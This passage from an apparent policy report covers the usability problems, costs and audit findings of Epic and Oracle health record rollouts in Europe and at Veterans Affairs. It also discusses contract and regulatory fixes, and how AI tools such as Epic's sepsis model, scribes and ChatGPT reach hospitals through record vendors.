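Comparing US clinicians with those abroad gives the best rough estimate of how much record time each cause accounts for. If US clinicians had used Epic as their foreign counterparts did in 2019, they would have spent about a third less time in it, and American conditions as a whole can plausibly account for that third. Extra time on notes made up about 11% of US record time, extra time on orders 12% and extra time on messages 9%. Billing rules can probably account for about a tenth of US record time through notes, and more if they also lengthen ordering. The extra time on messages probably takes up a larger share now.

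The other two thirds are common to clinicians in every country in the comparison. They include reading and writing that any record would require and time wasted by poor design, and the two cannot be separated using the logs. The closest measure of the time electronic records add compared with paper is the 16 minutes per four hours in the British hospitals, but that figure covers junior doctors on wards, not American clinics. Vendors are also not responsible for all the wasted time, since the Swiss survey traced much of the difference in usability ratings to the hospitals.

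Poor usability can explain only a modest share of the differences in burnout between physicians, even if the association is entirely causal. The burnout rate has also moved by more than 20 points within a single year without any comparable change in the software. Better software might still prevent many cases across the profession.

An ambient scribe could save physicians time by drafting notes, which are the largest item in the logs at 2.3 of 5.8 hours. But in Wisconsin the growth since 2019 came mostly from orders and messages, which a tool that only writes notes would not help with.

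## 2013 to 2026: what could still be changed after installation

By 2015 most US hospitals had electronic records, and clinicians could describe the faults in detail. Whether anyone could still fix a fault depended largely on which of the five layers it was in. A hospital could remove a pointless checkbox itself. Contract clauses that critics exposed in 2009 all stayed legal until Congress banned some of them in 2016. Clinicians at five large organisations in Europe and the United States objected strongly to a new vendor's system, but none of the five went back to its old one.

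### Vendor: Epic in four European countries

Cambridge University Hospitals in England switched to Epic in October 2014, at a cost of about £200 million. Abulibdeh and colleagues list emergency designations, diverted ambulances and senior executives' resignations as consequences. The hospitals were also running a large deficit, so the software was probably not the only reason for the resignations. England's health care inspectorate rated the organisation inadequate in 2015 and good in early 2017, with Epic in use throughout.

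Denmark's Capital Region and Region Zealand jointly bought Epic, which they named Sundhedsplatformen. The national audit office, Rigsrevisionen (2018), put the price at about DKK 2.8 billion, the largest IT investment in the history of Danish health care. The Capital Region started using it in 2016, more or less on time and on budget, which *Valg af Sundhedsplatformen EPIC* (Lauesen, 2017) calls a first for Denmark. A year later, some clinics were still much less productive than before. Lauesen timed consultations at one endocrinology clinic, where the doctor, a fast typist, spent 40% of the time at the computer without contact with the patient. Sinsky's team had found 37% in American examination rooms, using a slightly different measure. Danish doctors experienced this as a breakdown, but it may have been close to normal in the United States, where Epic designed its software.

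In June 2018 the Danish parliament's public accounts committee, Statsrevisorerne (2018), concluded that hospital activity had fallen much more than expected and that the Capital Region had started with an unfinished and faulty system after too little testing and training. According to the region's administration, Region Hovedstaden, managers had chosen nine areas to improve that spring and made a named director responsible for each. Repairs could also disrupt work. During an upgrade on the night before 3 February 2019, doctors and nurses in one emergency department had to transfer patients' information into the new version by hand.

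In *Opfølgning i sagen om Sundhedsplatformen*, Rigsrevisionen judged the region's work satisfactory and recommended closing the case. But the case concerned how hospitals registered and reported their activity, and the auditors did not ask whether the screens had become easier to use. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite research in which nearly a third of physicians were still deeply dissatisfied years after the launch. Clinicians in Finland were also unimpressed with Apotti, a €408 million Epic system, and fewer than 10% agreed that it had improved the quality of care.

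Norway started last and could have learned from the others. The health authority for Central Norway signed with Epic in 2019 for Helseplattformen, a single record for hospitals and municipal services. The municipality of Trondheim used it first, and its staff soon reported poor usability and trouble sending messages. Health workers in Denmark and Finland had already met many of the same problems. Riksrevisjonen, Norway's Auditor General, found that the company running the system left the faults unresolved, and St. Olavs hospital in Trondheim went live with them in November 2022. The hospital started a year later than planned, according to Boston Consulting Group's *Ekstern evaluering av Helseplattformen* (2023), but the faults still had not been fixed.

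*Innføringen av Helseplattformen har truet pasientsikkerheten* (2024), by Riksrevisjonen and Trondheim kommunerevisjon, summarises two audits published on 24 October 2024. They found that introducing Helseplattformen had threatened patient safety in the municipality and the wider region. The system was slow and unintuitive, and the municipality lost much of the benefit of a shared record because general practitioners did not use it. Riksrevisjonen gave its most severe grade of criticism, which it seldom uses. Digi.no's *Helseplattformen får totalslakt* reports that the health minister nevertheless declined to scrap the system. The region's last hospital trust went live with it sixteen days after the audits.

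Riksrevisjonen's recommendations assumed that the region would keep Epic. It recommended getting more municipalities and doctors to use the system, making it easier to use, stabilising the company that runs it and improving governance. Stortinget's *Innstilling fra helse- og omsorgskomiteen*, a report by the Norwegian parliament's health committee, covers two proposals from members of parliament in the 2024–25 session that went further. The first was for an analysis comparing the costs of terminating and continuing the contract, and the second was for a process to replace the system and dismiss the health authority's board. In 2026 Dalin, Indgaard and colleagues, in *Representantforslag 155 S (2025–2026)*, asked the government to plan to end the Epic contract and replace it with a market of products that are easy to swap for one another.

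In its reply, *Notat vedr. representantforslag om å avvikle Helseplattformen* (2026), the health authority Helse Midt-Norge concedes that usability is low and that doctors rate it lower than other staff do. It also reports that activity fell at each hospital trust when the system arrived and then recovered. By 2025 St. Olavs was treating 13.2% more than in 2019, and the region's waiting list in March 2026 was 8.5% shorter than before the first installation. These figures come from the system's owner and, without a comparison region, cannot show how much activity would have grown with other software. According to Kommunal Rapport (2025), an outside review found that Helseplattformen had made health workers less efficient, but also that hospitals and municipalities cooperated better and readmitted fewer patients.

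Helse Midt-Norge's memo also shows when going back became impractical. Helseplattformen has replaced more than 50 applications and exchanges data with about 200 other systems. The hospitals' old record, Doculive, ran until October 2025. By then Central Norway was its only user in the world, and it depended on old versions of Microsoft Office that no longer received security updates. A hospital that wanted to reverse the change in early 2023 could still have returned to Doculive, though it was not a good option. Since October 2025, leaving Epic has meant buying and installing a third system.

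### Vendor: the pause at Veterans Affairs

Of the five, only the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) stopped for a long time because of what clinicians said. Its home-built record, VistA, is more than 30 years old, costly to maintain and poor at exchanging records with other systems. The VA abandoned three attempts to modernise it before choosing Cerner, now Oracle Health, in 2017. The Defense Department was already installing the same product, so service members' records would carry over when they became veterans.

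The first site, in Spokane, Washington, went live in October 2020. In July 2022 the department's inspector general reported that the software there had sent more than 11,000 orders for care to a queue that staff did not know about, and that reviewers had identified 149 cases of harm. Four more sites started in 2022. In April 2023 the department halted the rollout because veterans and clinicians said the system was not meeting expectations. Harris (2026) calls what followed a "reset" in *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. During the reset, the department worked on the five existing sites and added only one, a joint centre with the military.

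The department could pause because about 165 of its 170 sites still ran VistA. A site-by-site rollout leaves most of the organisation with a working alternative, whereas a hospital that changes everything in one night has none. But the five sites that had complained kept the new system during the pause, and their staff got repairs to it.

Installation has since resumed at a faster pace. GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, published on 18 November 2026, reports 13 new sites in six months, whereas the first six took from October 2020 to March 2024. The department plans 26 more in 2027 and wants to finish by 2031. There are some signs that the reset worked. GAO verified that several sites went live with no critical or severe faults outstanding from testing, and VA officials say the four Michigan hospitals that started in 2026 are generally meeting their performance targets. Clinicians'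 views are still unclear because a survey of their satisfaction is unfinished. The department also has not arranged the independent assessment of the system in daily use that GAO recommended in 2023, and Harris treats that omission as a risk to patients. By November 2026, the department had not fully implemented 11 of GAO's 18 recommendations.

The rising contract ceiling shows how much a half-finished migration weakens the buyer. The contract began at $10 billion. In August 2026 the department raised the ceiling to $27 billion, and few in Congress knew beforehand, according to Will (2026), in *Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract*. Mike Sicilia, now Oracle's chief executive, had told senators in 2022 that the company would absorb the cost of performance and workflow problems above the original ceiling. A House committee voted unanimously to subpoena the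 company, and one member said he would end the contract. But the department called extending the contract necessary until every medical centre had moved, in a notice quoted by Graham (2026), in *VA seeks to extend its Oracle health record contract through 2031*. Sicilia told lawmakers in November that the project's wider scope explained the increase, according to Hughes (2026), in *Lawmakers press Oracle CEO on ballooning VA EHR modernization costs*.

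Estimates of the total cost keep changing. An outside institute put it at $49.8 billion in 2022, including $17.1 billion to run the system after installation. *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B* (Oliverio, 2026) gives the department's latest figure as $56.5 billion, and federal auditors have not yet seen the records behind it. Leaving Oracle now would mean replacing the system at 19 sites and finding another successor for VistA everywhere else. That gives Oracle a strong bargaining position whether or not its price is fair.

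The more of its old system an organisation had kept running, the more easily it could still change vendors. Clinicians' objections led to repairs and funding for usability, and at Veterans Affairs to a three-year delay. They have not yet brought back an old system at any of the five organisations, as they did at Cedars-Sinai in 2003.

### Data structure and screens

Some data faults could be fixed after installation. The Danish regions were sending faulty activity data to the national patient register, but after an upgrade in June 2019 only about 2% of reports contained technical errors, according to Region Hovedstaden. It probably helped that the errors showed up both in the register and in audits. Faults that only clinicians see have lasted longer. GAO reported in February 2022 that VA clinicians were having trouble with the quality of data copied from the old system, and recommended that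 VA set targets for data quality. In August 2026, GAO still lacked the evidence to say that VA had complied.

In 2024, two years after Helseplattformen went live at St. Olavs, the Norwegian government proposed an extra NOK 200 million to make the system easier to use. That is about 5% of the NOK 3.7 billion that Abulibdeh and colleagues give as the project's cost. Helse Midt-Norge reports that staff now judge the system less negatively, but it still describes usability as low.

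Vendors say they have changed how they design. Epic's designers visit hospitals, and clinicians carried out 1,700 user tests at one recent event, according to TechTarget's *How clinicians are helping shape EHR design*. That is far more testing than in the certification reports of 2013 and 2014, when many vendors used fewer than 15 testers. But nobody has published what the 1,700 tests changed, and independent ratings show little sign of improvement so far. The Swiss survey of December 2024 found usability about the same as in earlier studies.

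A vendor's new screen also has to suit everyone. Epic's design director told TechTarget that hundreds of thousands of users "all want different things". Epic provides a standard core that specialist physicians help define, and allows some local changes. MEDITECH lets customers choose between a version they can build on and a preconfigured one, and smaller hospitals with few IT staff often choose the preconfigured one. This saves them money, but they give up part of the configuration layer, where most of the cheap repairs have happened.

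### Configuration: cheap repairs

In October 2017 Hawaii Pacific Health, a group of four hospitals, asked its staff to nominate anything in the electronic record that was badly designed, unnecessary or just plain stupid. Melinda Ashton, the physician who led the programme, described it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* a year later. Staff nominated a row that nurses had to click every hour for every patient to confirm that they had looked in. Each click took about 24 seconds, which added up to some 1,700 hours of nursing time a month across the four hospitals. The hospitals deleted the row without having to negotiate with the vendor, and nurses still visited their patients.

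Hawaii Pacific also removed ten of the twelve alerts that physicians saw most often, because physicians were ignoring them. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee made a larger effort. Its 419 alerts fired about 488,000 times a week. In two three-month rounds, volunteers reviewed 84 of them and rewrote or retired those that did not help. This cut the weekly total by about 15%, leaving more than 400,000 alerts a week. The 75% cut described earlier took a complete redesign.

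These programmes mostly measured clicks, hours or alerts, and very few followed patients to see whether fewer warnings led to fewer injuries. The reductions are credible because they come from the software's own logs, but a hospital that deletes alerts risks deleting a useful one.

Even simple repairs need someone with the authority to make them. Before 2017 any manager at Hawaii Pacific could have asked why nurses clicked that row, but apparently nobody had. The same change takes longer in a larger, more centralised organisation. The VA decided that resolving change requests within 80 days was a stable baseline and set a target of maintaining it. Brunner's interviewees, at hospitals that had moved to a single vendor, described similar waits.

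### Contract: who pays and who may speak

In 2009, Ross Koppel, who had led the Pennsylvania study of ordering errors, and David Kreda examined vendors' contracts in the medical journal *JAMA*. They described "hold harmless" clauses, under which the vendor is not liable when its software contributes to an injury. The usual justification is that a trained clinician should notice the software's mistakes before they harm a patient. If a screen displays an old weight for a child and a doctor prescribes an overdose from it, the doctor and the hospital are liable under such a clause, even if the vendor already knew about the fault. Other contracts contained "gag" clauses, which stopped users from publicly showing the faults they had found. As a result, a hospital could start using software with an error that another hospital had documented a year before.

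Vendors have a reasonable argument for part of this. Hospitals choose many of their own settings, and the studies of drug warnings show how much those choices matter, so a vendor should not have to pay because a hospital set a default dose too high. But the same clause also covers faults that hospitals cannot change, such as the Swiss system moving a steroid's start date.

Congress addressed gag clauses in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 by making open communication a condition of certification. A vendor that punishes a customer for describing a usability or safety problem can now lose the certificate its customers need. ONC's rule put the ban into effect in 2020, eleven years after Koppel and Kreda's article, and lets users share screenshots, within limits. It is not known whether clinicians now publish more reports of faults. The Swiss survey suggests that contracts were only one obstacle,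 since about one in six physicians who had seen a dangerous incident told nobody.

Hold-harmless clauses remained in use. In March 2026, Abulibdeh and colleagues still listed them among the things regulators should review, and called for vendors to share liability when a defect kills or seriously injures a patient. The difference is probably financial. A vendor loses little on each sale by letting customers speak, but accepting liability would expose it to claims from thousands of hospitals, and it would raise prices to cover them.

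### Regulation: the safety centre that Congress did not fund

The Institute of Medicine returned to health software in 2011 with *Health IT and Patient Safety*. Its committee could not determine how often the software injured patients, partly because contracts discouraged reporting. It recommended that vendors register their products and report deaths and serious injuries, and that Congress create an independent body to investigate these incidents, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. If vendors made too little progress, the Food and Drug Administration should regulate the software. One member, the physician Richard Cook, dissented and wanted the agency to regulate it as a medical device from the start.

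In 2014, three federal agencies proposed a milder version, a national centre where hospitals and vendors would share reports of software faults and work out solutions, with no power to investigate or punish. The administration asked Congress for $5 million to start it in the 2016 budget, less than 0.02 per cent of what the subsidy programme paid out. Congress did not provide the money, so no national body can combine what hospitals learn separately. Researchers such as Howe's team have had to search millions of general incident reports for the few that name a product.

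Rules on data exchange got further. The Cures Act also banned information blocking, or obstructing the exchange of patients' data without a good reason, and set penalties for vendors of up to $1 million per violation. Vendors had to comply from April 2021, and the government could impose the penalties from September 2023. Abulibdeh and colleagues found little public information about enforcement in early 2026. They also argue that a vendor can adopt the required exchange standards and still make its own network work better than connections to other networks. The dispute between Epic and Particle Health, a company that retrieves patient records for its customers, shows how hard the rule is to apply. Particle alleges that Epic cut off Particle's customers for more than six months. Epic denies wrongdoing and had raised security complaints about Particle, and the law accepts protecting patients'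 privacy as a good reason.

The European Union's European Health Data Space regulation, in force since 2025, requires vendors to show through testing, before they sell a record system, that it can exchange data. The deadlines run from 2027 to 2030. Copenhagen and Helsinki bought their systems years before the rule, and it does not apply in Cambridge because the United Kingdom has left the EU. It may still help the Danish and Finnish hospitals, because a record system that can export its data in a standard form is cheaper to leave. Nobody will know for some years whether small vendors can afford the tests.

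The table compares the main interventions. "Proposed" is the year someone first publicly asked for the change or, for local repairs, the year work began.

| Intervention | Proposed | Done | Layer | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw Epic in Central Norway | 2024 | Still in use in 2026 | Vendor | Unknown; one proposal asked for an estimate | Repairs and a usability programme |
| Pause the VA rollout | 2021 | 2023 to 2026 | Vendor | Raised the programme's cost by an unknown amount | Fewer severe faults at new sites; satisfaction unknown |
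| Repair Danish activity reporting | 2018 | 2019 | Data structure | Staff time and an upgrade | About 2% of reports with technical errors |
| Improve usability in Central Norway | 2024 | Under way | Screen design and configuration | NOK 200 million proposed | Less negative ratings, still low |
| Remove hourly click in Hawaii | 2017 | By 2018 | Configuration | Staff time | About 1,700 nursing hours saved a month |
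| Review alerts at Vanderbilt | About 2021 | By 2022 | Configuration | Staff time | About 15% fewer alerts |
| Ban gag clauses | 2009 | 2020 | Contract | Little for vendors | Users may show faults; effect unmeasured |
| End hold-harmless clauses | 2009 | Not done | Contract | Liability claims, higher prices | Clauses remain |
| Create a safety centre | 2011 | Not done | Regulation | $5 million requested | No national collection of software faults |
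| Ban information blocking | 2015 | Law 2016, penalties 2023 | Regulation | Up to $1 million per violation | Little visible enforcement |

The table is selective and makes local repairs look more successful than they were, because hospitals seldom publish the ones that failed. It also omits the most important regulatory change of the period, the end of the counting rules for office notes in 2021, which did not shorten the time Wisconsin physicians spent on notes.

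### Four questions to ask of a feature

The cases suggest four questions that buyers can ask before a purchase to judge which features will be hard to correct afterwards. These questions are this report's inference from one industry's history, and no study has tested them.

It matters whether the person harmed is also the buyer. The nurses in Hawaii who had to click every hour and the patients in Spokane whose orders disappeared did not buy the software. A buyer who feels the harm will look for it during the purchase and will have a contract to back up any complaint. Otherwise, the buyer will hear about it later, from people with less influence.

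Before purchase, a committee can compare prices and watch a demonstration, but it cannot see how a screen behaves at three in the morning with two charts open, or what the contract will mean after an injury. Danish and Finnish experience was available to Norway, but its project still went ahead with similar faults. Being able to see faults in advance helps only if someone with the power to delay the project is looking for them.

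Some changes were harder than others to make after installation. Deleting a row from its electronic record took Hawaii Pacific some staff time. A centre for collecting faults would have cost a few million dollars, but it needed vendors and hospitals to record incidents in a comparable way, and nobody can recover the data lost in each year without one. Usability testing before certification was easy to add in 2010. By 2015, when the medical societies asked for it, a redesign meant retraining most of the country's clinicians.

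The evidence is clearest that other systems come to depend on an installed health record. Helseplattformen was connected to some 200 systems within about three years. Such a record can still be replaced, but at great expense. The VA is replacing one that its hospitals have relied on for three decades, at a cost of about $50 billion.

The first two questions help predict whether anyone will object in time, and the other two how hard it will be to act on the objection. A feature like the hourly click, for which the answers are yes, yes, no and no, can waste hours for years and then be removed in an afternoon once someone asks about it. For wrong-patient errors and closed data formats, the answer to nearly all four is yes. Hold-harmless clauses fit less well, because any hospital's lawyer can read them before signing and no other system depends on them. They have lasted because a single hospital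 that refuses one may have no other vendor, so anyone using the four questions should also ask how many vendors are left.

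## 2017 to 2026: AI reaches clinicians through the record vendor

Hospitals went on to get much of their artificial intelligence from the vendors that supplied their records. The first widely used product, which came years before language models reached hospitals, was a formula in Epic's record that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, and many of the warning signs were already in the chart.

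### The sepsis model

Epic built its sepsis prediction model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Every 15 minutes, the model turned a patient's vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and other data into a score from 0 to 100, and it alerted staff when the score passed a threshold. UCHealth, a health system in Colorado, licensed the model in 2017 and compared it with its own warning programme in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019).

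Hundreds of hospitals had Epic's sepsis model by 2021, when University of Michigan researchers published the test that made its weaknesses widely known. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic's model got 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported.

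At a threshold score of 6, the model set off alerts for 6,971 patients (18% of the total) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it caught, was 33%. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it caught had not received antibiotics promptly, so it seldom added much to what doctors were already doing.

About one in eight patients who set off an alert had sepsis. Robert Wachter, in *Damn it, they're good*, gives a much worse ratio of more than 100 patients without sepsis for each one with it. That ratio probably comes from counting every repeated alert and checking whether sepsis followed within hours. By either measure, doctors had good reason to start ignoring the alerts.

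Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. They disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which one of the Michigan researchers called imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so a doctor who ordered antibiotics for suspected sepsis could raise the patient's score and trigger an alert for a condition the doctor already suspected.

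Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the company replaced the fixed formula with a model that each hospital trains on its own patients, and adopted a clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, roughly twice the share for the original.

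Each hospital still needs to set its own alert threshold for the new version. The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The study did not test whether the model saves lives.

Hospitals were slow to change versions. In August 2025, nearly three years after the new model's release, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original. All four health systems in the study had used the original for their alerts before replacing it. Michigan replaced it in late 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published their results.

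The change was simple because the four systems altered nothing in their clinical routine except which model triggered the alert. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently first, but could not because the hospitals depended on the alerts for care. Training the new version on local data also takes work, which may explain some of the delay elsewhere. Epic had supplied a fix for a known fault, but many customers kept running the faulty version.

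### Four hospitals in five

Hospitals commonly get predictive models from their record vendor, as they did the sepsis model. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey for the federal government and found that 71% of hospitals used predictive models in 2024. Of those hospitals, 80% used models from their record vendor, 52% used models from other companies and 50% built their own, with many using more than one source. Wachter cites 79% for vendor models in the previous year's data.

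These numbers somewhat overstate the vendors' position, because the survey asked only about models inside the record or launched from it. About half of hospitals replied, which is a second limitation. The difference between vendors is too large for these two limitations to explain. Among hospitals using the market leader's record, 90% had predictive models, compared with 50% of those using another vendor's record.

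Chang and colleagues suggest that hospitals may not be locked in to their vendor, because models from other sources were spreading quickly in billing and scheduling. Among hospitals that used only outside or home-built models, 73% used them for billing, compared with 58% of hospitals with vendor models. For recommending treatments, the figures were 16% and 53%. Competition was therefore strongest in administrative work, and hospitals that used AI to influence treatment mostly had their vendor's models. Some of the growth in billing came from a few large hospital groups adopting a tool at all their sites at once.

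Epic's generative tools, which are built on language models, also spread quickly. The company said in early 2026 that 85% of its customers were using at least one. That threshold is low, since a hospital using one tool in one clinic counts the same as a hospital using all of them.

### Epic's partners become its competitors

Epic habitually builds everything itself, but at first it seemed to make an exception for ambient scribes. It formed partnerships with Abridge, a start-up it also invested in, and with Nuance, which Microsoft had bought in 2022 for $19.7 billion. Both partners could then advertise easier integration with Epic's record. Rival scribe companies told Wachter that the partnerships were more marketing than practical advantage.

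In August 2025 Epic announced its own scribe. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic unveils AI solutions for clinicians, patients and RCM* reports that the company expected limited use by early 2026 and said customers could keep using other scribes. Microsoft supplied some of the technology, according to a news story reprinted in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2025). Microsoft was a former partner and still sold a scribe of its own. Abridge had to explain to customers and investors why customers would still need its product.

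Epic released the product, AI Charting, on 4 February 2026. It listens to the visit, drafts the note and queues orders, according to Axios' *Health tech startups grapple with EHRs' embrace of AI* (2026). Queuing orders matters because a scribe that only writes notes does not reduce the ordering time that had grown so quickly in Wisconsin.

According to Epic, by August 2026 physicians in more than 70 specialties were using its scribe, and 11 health systems had a version for bedside nurses. Epic's figures do not include how many visits the scribe covers or how many customers dropped a rival product for it.

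Scribes from different companies have also become more alike. Sara Murray, the chief health AI officer at the University of California, San Francisco, told Wachter that as the differences narrow, price and integration with the record will probably decide purchases. Epic controls the integration and can set a low price for its own scribe, AI Charting. HIT Consultant called AI Charting an existential threat to Abridge, Ambience and Nabla, and predicted that some hospitals would pause or cancel contracts with them.

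Some hospitals have begun to drop other vendors' AI tools. HFMA's *Why hospitals and health systems are trimming vendors from their AI roster* (2026) describes Epic's AI as an alternative to adding another vendor, and *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) reports that technology leaders are abandoning products that patients ignored or that Epic had made redundant. Replacing a tool with a better or cheaper one is healthy, but it leaves fewer alternatives if the replacement disappoints.

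### One hundred and twenty features

Judy Faulkner, Epic's founder and chief executive, told customers at the company's August 2026 meeting that they could choose from 120 AI features. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) describes the main ones. An assistant called Art summarises charts and drafts notes for clinicians, Emmie answers patients' questions, and Penny helps with billing. A newer tool, Ergo Visit, summarises the record and guides a clinician through an outpatient appointment. Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first health system to use it, according to *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026).

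The integration has clinical value. Art's summaries can include notes from other hospitals that use Epic's exchange network, and 68% of the users Epic surveyed said such summaries had shown them information they would not otherwise have found. An outside company would need access to the same network to match this.

Epic also presented Agent Factory, a platform on which hospitals can adapt its AI agents or build their own without writing code. ECU Health, an early user, estimates that it saves 20 hours a week with an agent it built to summarise patient transfer requests. Tools like this give hospitals back some of the local control that Brunner's interviewees lost when they moved to a single vendor. But an agent built on Epic's platform probably will not run anywhere else, so a hospital that changed vendor would have to rebuild its useful agents.

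A hospital can buy these products one at a time or pay a single price for all of them. Penn State Health, which is moving from Oracle Health to Epic, contracted for the whole set and is deciding which tools to switch on at the start, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why Penn State Health is adopting Epic’s entire AI suite*. Inspira Health in New Jersey launched Epic in July 2026 with more than 50 of the company's AI tools and predictive models running from the first day, Becker's Hospital Review's *Inspira launches Epic EHR with 50 AI suite tools* reports. Inspira's president expected the new system to let the organization turn off about 100 applications from other companies.

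The health system Memorial Health took the opposite course with about the same number of tools, holding back 50 of Epic's AI features and planning to introduce them gradually under clinical oversight (Diaz, 2026, *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features*). Gradual introduction makes faults easier to trace. If Inspira's error rate rises in the first month, its managers will have to separate the effects of a new record system from those of more than 50 new tools. Memorial's decision also shows that a customer can refuse AI features and keep the record system, which no hospital could do with an ordering screen.

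### ChatGPT inside Epic

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that hospitals could connect Epic to ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for medical organisations. According to OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026), a clinician can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit and get an answer with references to the chart. Some hospitals can also place ChatGPT inside the record's screens. Seven health systems took part in the launch, including Cedars-Sinai, whose doctors had forced the hospital to switch off its ordering software in 2003.

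Physicians working with OpenAI rated answers in 27 kinds of clinical task, and 99.1% of their 4,363 ratings were "safe". About 40 ratings were therefore "unsafe", and the figures come from OpenAI, which sells the product. Ratings of written answers are also weak evidence of what a busy doctor would do with them.

The launch of OpenAI's Epic plugin weakens the claim that Epic has closed its record to competitors, since one of the world's largest AI companies can now work inside it. But each hospital has to arrange the connection with its own Epic team. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* explains that administrators must request the app in Epic and that every user signs in with an Epic account. OpenAI can meet these requirements easily, but a start-up with three customers may find them harder.

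### What 112 executives said

Redesign Health's *The Epic Effect* (2026) is the most detailed account of how Epic's customers choose AI. Redesign Health, a venture capital firm that invests in health companies, wrote the report for founders and investors. Between October 2025 and March 2026, it surveyed 112 senior leaders at health systems that use Epic. More than a third were chief executives, and two thirds had the final say on software purchases.

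Of these leaders, 71% described their organisation as "Epic-first", meaning it uses Epic's products whenever possible. The other 29% said they compared Epic and outside products equally, and nobody preferred outside products by default. When asked why they had chosen Epic over an alternative, 48% said its capabilities were good enough. Almost half would buy an outside product only if it offered a significantly higher return, and another 29% only if it offered a somewhat higher one.

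The leaders were also very confident in products they could not yet use. About 60% were completely confident that Epic's new AI would match the best outside products, and another 31% were significantly confident. After Epic's announcements in August 2025, two thirds became more interested in its products.

Redesign Health's survey is better evidence of which vendors executives are inclined to trust than of what hospitals will buy. More than half of its sample came from for-profit community hospital systems, whereas only about one in ten hospitals in Chang and colleagues' survey was for-profit. The attitudes that executives reported to Redesign Health were also not entirely consistent. Although the survey asked about Epic, 64% said they were likely to buy from a start-up with three or fewer customers, and they named AI for clinicians, such as scribes, as the area where start-ups had the best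 chance. Redesign Health suspects that this reflects scribes the hospitals had tried before Epic announced its own.

### The *JAMA* viewpoint

Three UCSF researchers argued against Epic's position in a 2026 viewpoint in the medical journal *JAMA*: Murray; Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine; and Julia Adler-Milstein, who co-authored the 2018 study of hospital mortality. According to Wachter's summary, the viewpoint argues that Epic's dominance is likely to stifle investment and innovation in AI for hospitals. The three also propose policies that would make outside tools easier to connect. Adler-Milstein has since argued that market forces alone will not weaken Epic's dominance, according to HealSecurity's *UCSF’s Adler-Milstein Says Stay-in-Suite Pull for Clinical AI is Strong*.

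Wachter reports one administrator's view that a health system would take an Epic tool graded B over an outside tool graded A-minus. Wachter also reports that Epic usually announces tools 6 to 12 months before release, and that hospitals that might have bought something else wait. Hospitals can have good reasons to prefer Epic. Its tools need little integration, and a hospital can be sure that the company will exist in five years, which no start-up can promise. If a scribe company failed in the middle of a contract, that would also be a safety problem.

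Wachter declares that he advises three companies that may compete with Epic (Notable, Commure and Arbiter) and that he uses Epic as a clinician. Commure may compete more directly than this suggests, because Axios reports that its main backer is positioning it as a record vendor. UCSF is also a pilot partner for OpenAI's connection to Epic. Wachter nonetheless praises Epic at length and says it had the best product when hospitals were buying record systems.

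His argument is weakest where he infers harm from Epic's dominance. He cites a review in which none of Epic's decision-support tools had an area under the curve above 0.79, and infers that specialised companies probably do better. But he concedes that comparable data on start-ups' products are hard to find, and Epic's revised sepsis model, after local training, exceeded 0.79 at all four health systems that tested it. There is good evidence that hospitals favour Epic's tools, but only weak evidence that patients get worse care as a result.

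### Where the comparison with records holds

Hospitals bought the record their neighbours had because data moved more easily, and they now buy the assistant that comes with the record for much the same reason. In Redesign Health's survey, 74% of respondents said ease of integration influences how they buy.

Bundling keeps competitors out, unlike the costs of migrating records, which mostly keep hospitals from leaving their vendor. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group with 1,000 physicians is choosing an AI scribe. An outside product costs $200 per physician per month, or $2.4 million a year, and Epic's costs $150, or $1.8 million. The outside scribe has to be worth $0.6 million a year more than Epic's to justify its price. If the group has already bought Epic's whole suite, Epic's scribe adds nothing to the bill, so the outside scribe has to be worth $2.4 million a year more. The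 bundle makes the required difference in value four times as large, without making it any more expensive to leave Epic's scribe.

Early announcements have a similar effect. Of the 167 projects Epic presented in August 2025, it had finished 84 on time a year later, and 76 were still in progress, which Faulkner counted as on track. A hospital that postponed a purchase in 2025 to wait for one of these projects had about an even chance of still waiting in August 2026. Epic previewed Agent Factory in spring 2026, but it will not be widely available until 2027.

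The differences are also substantial.

| | Health records | AI assistants in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to buy | Subsidies and penalties with dates | Competition and staff demand, with no federal deadline |
| Trial before commitment | Demonstrations only; the whole hospital changes at once | One clinic or one feature at a time |
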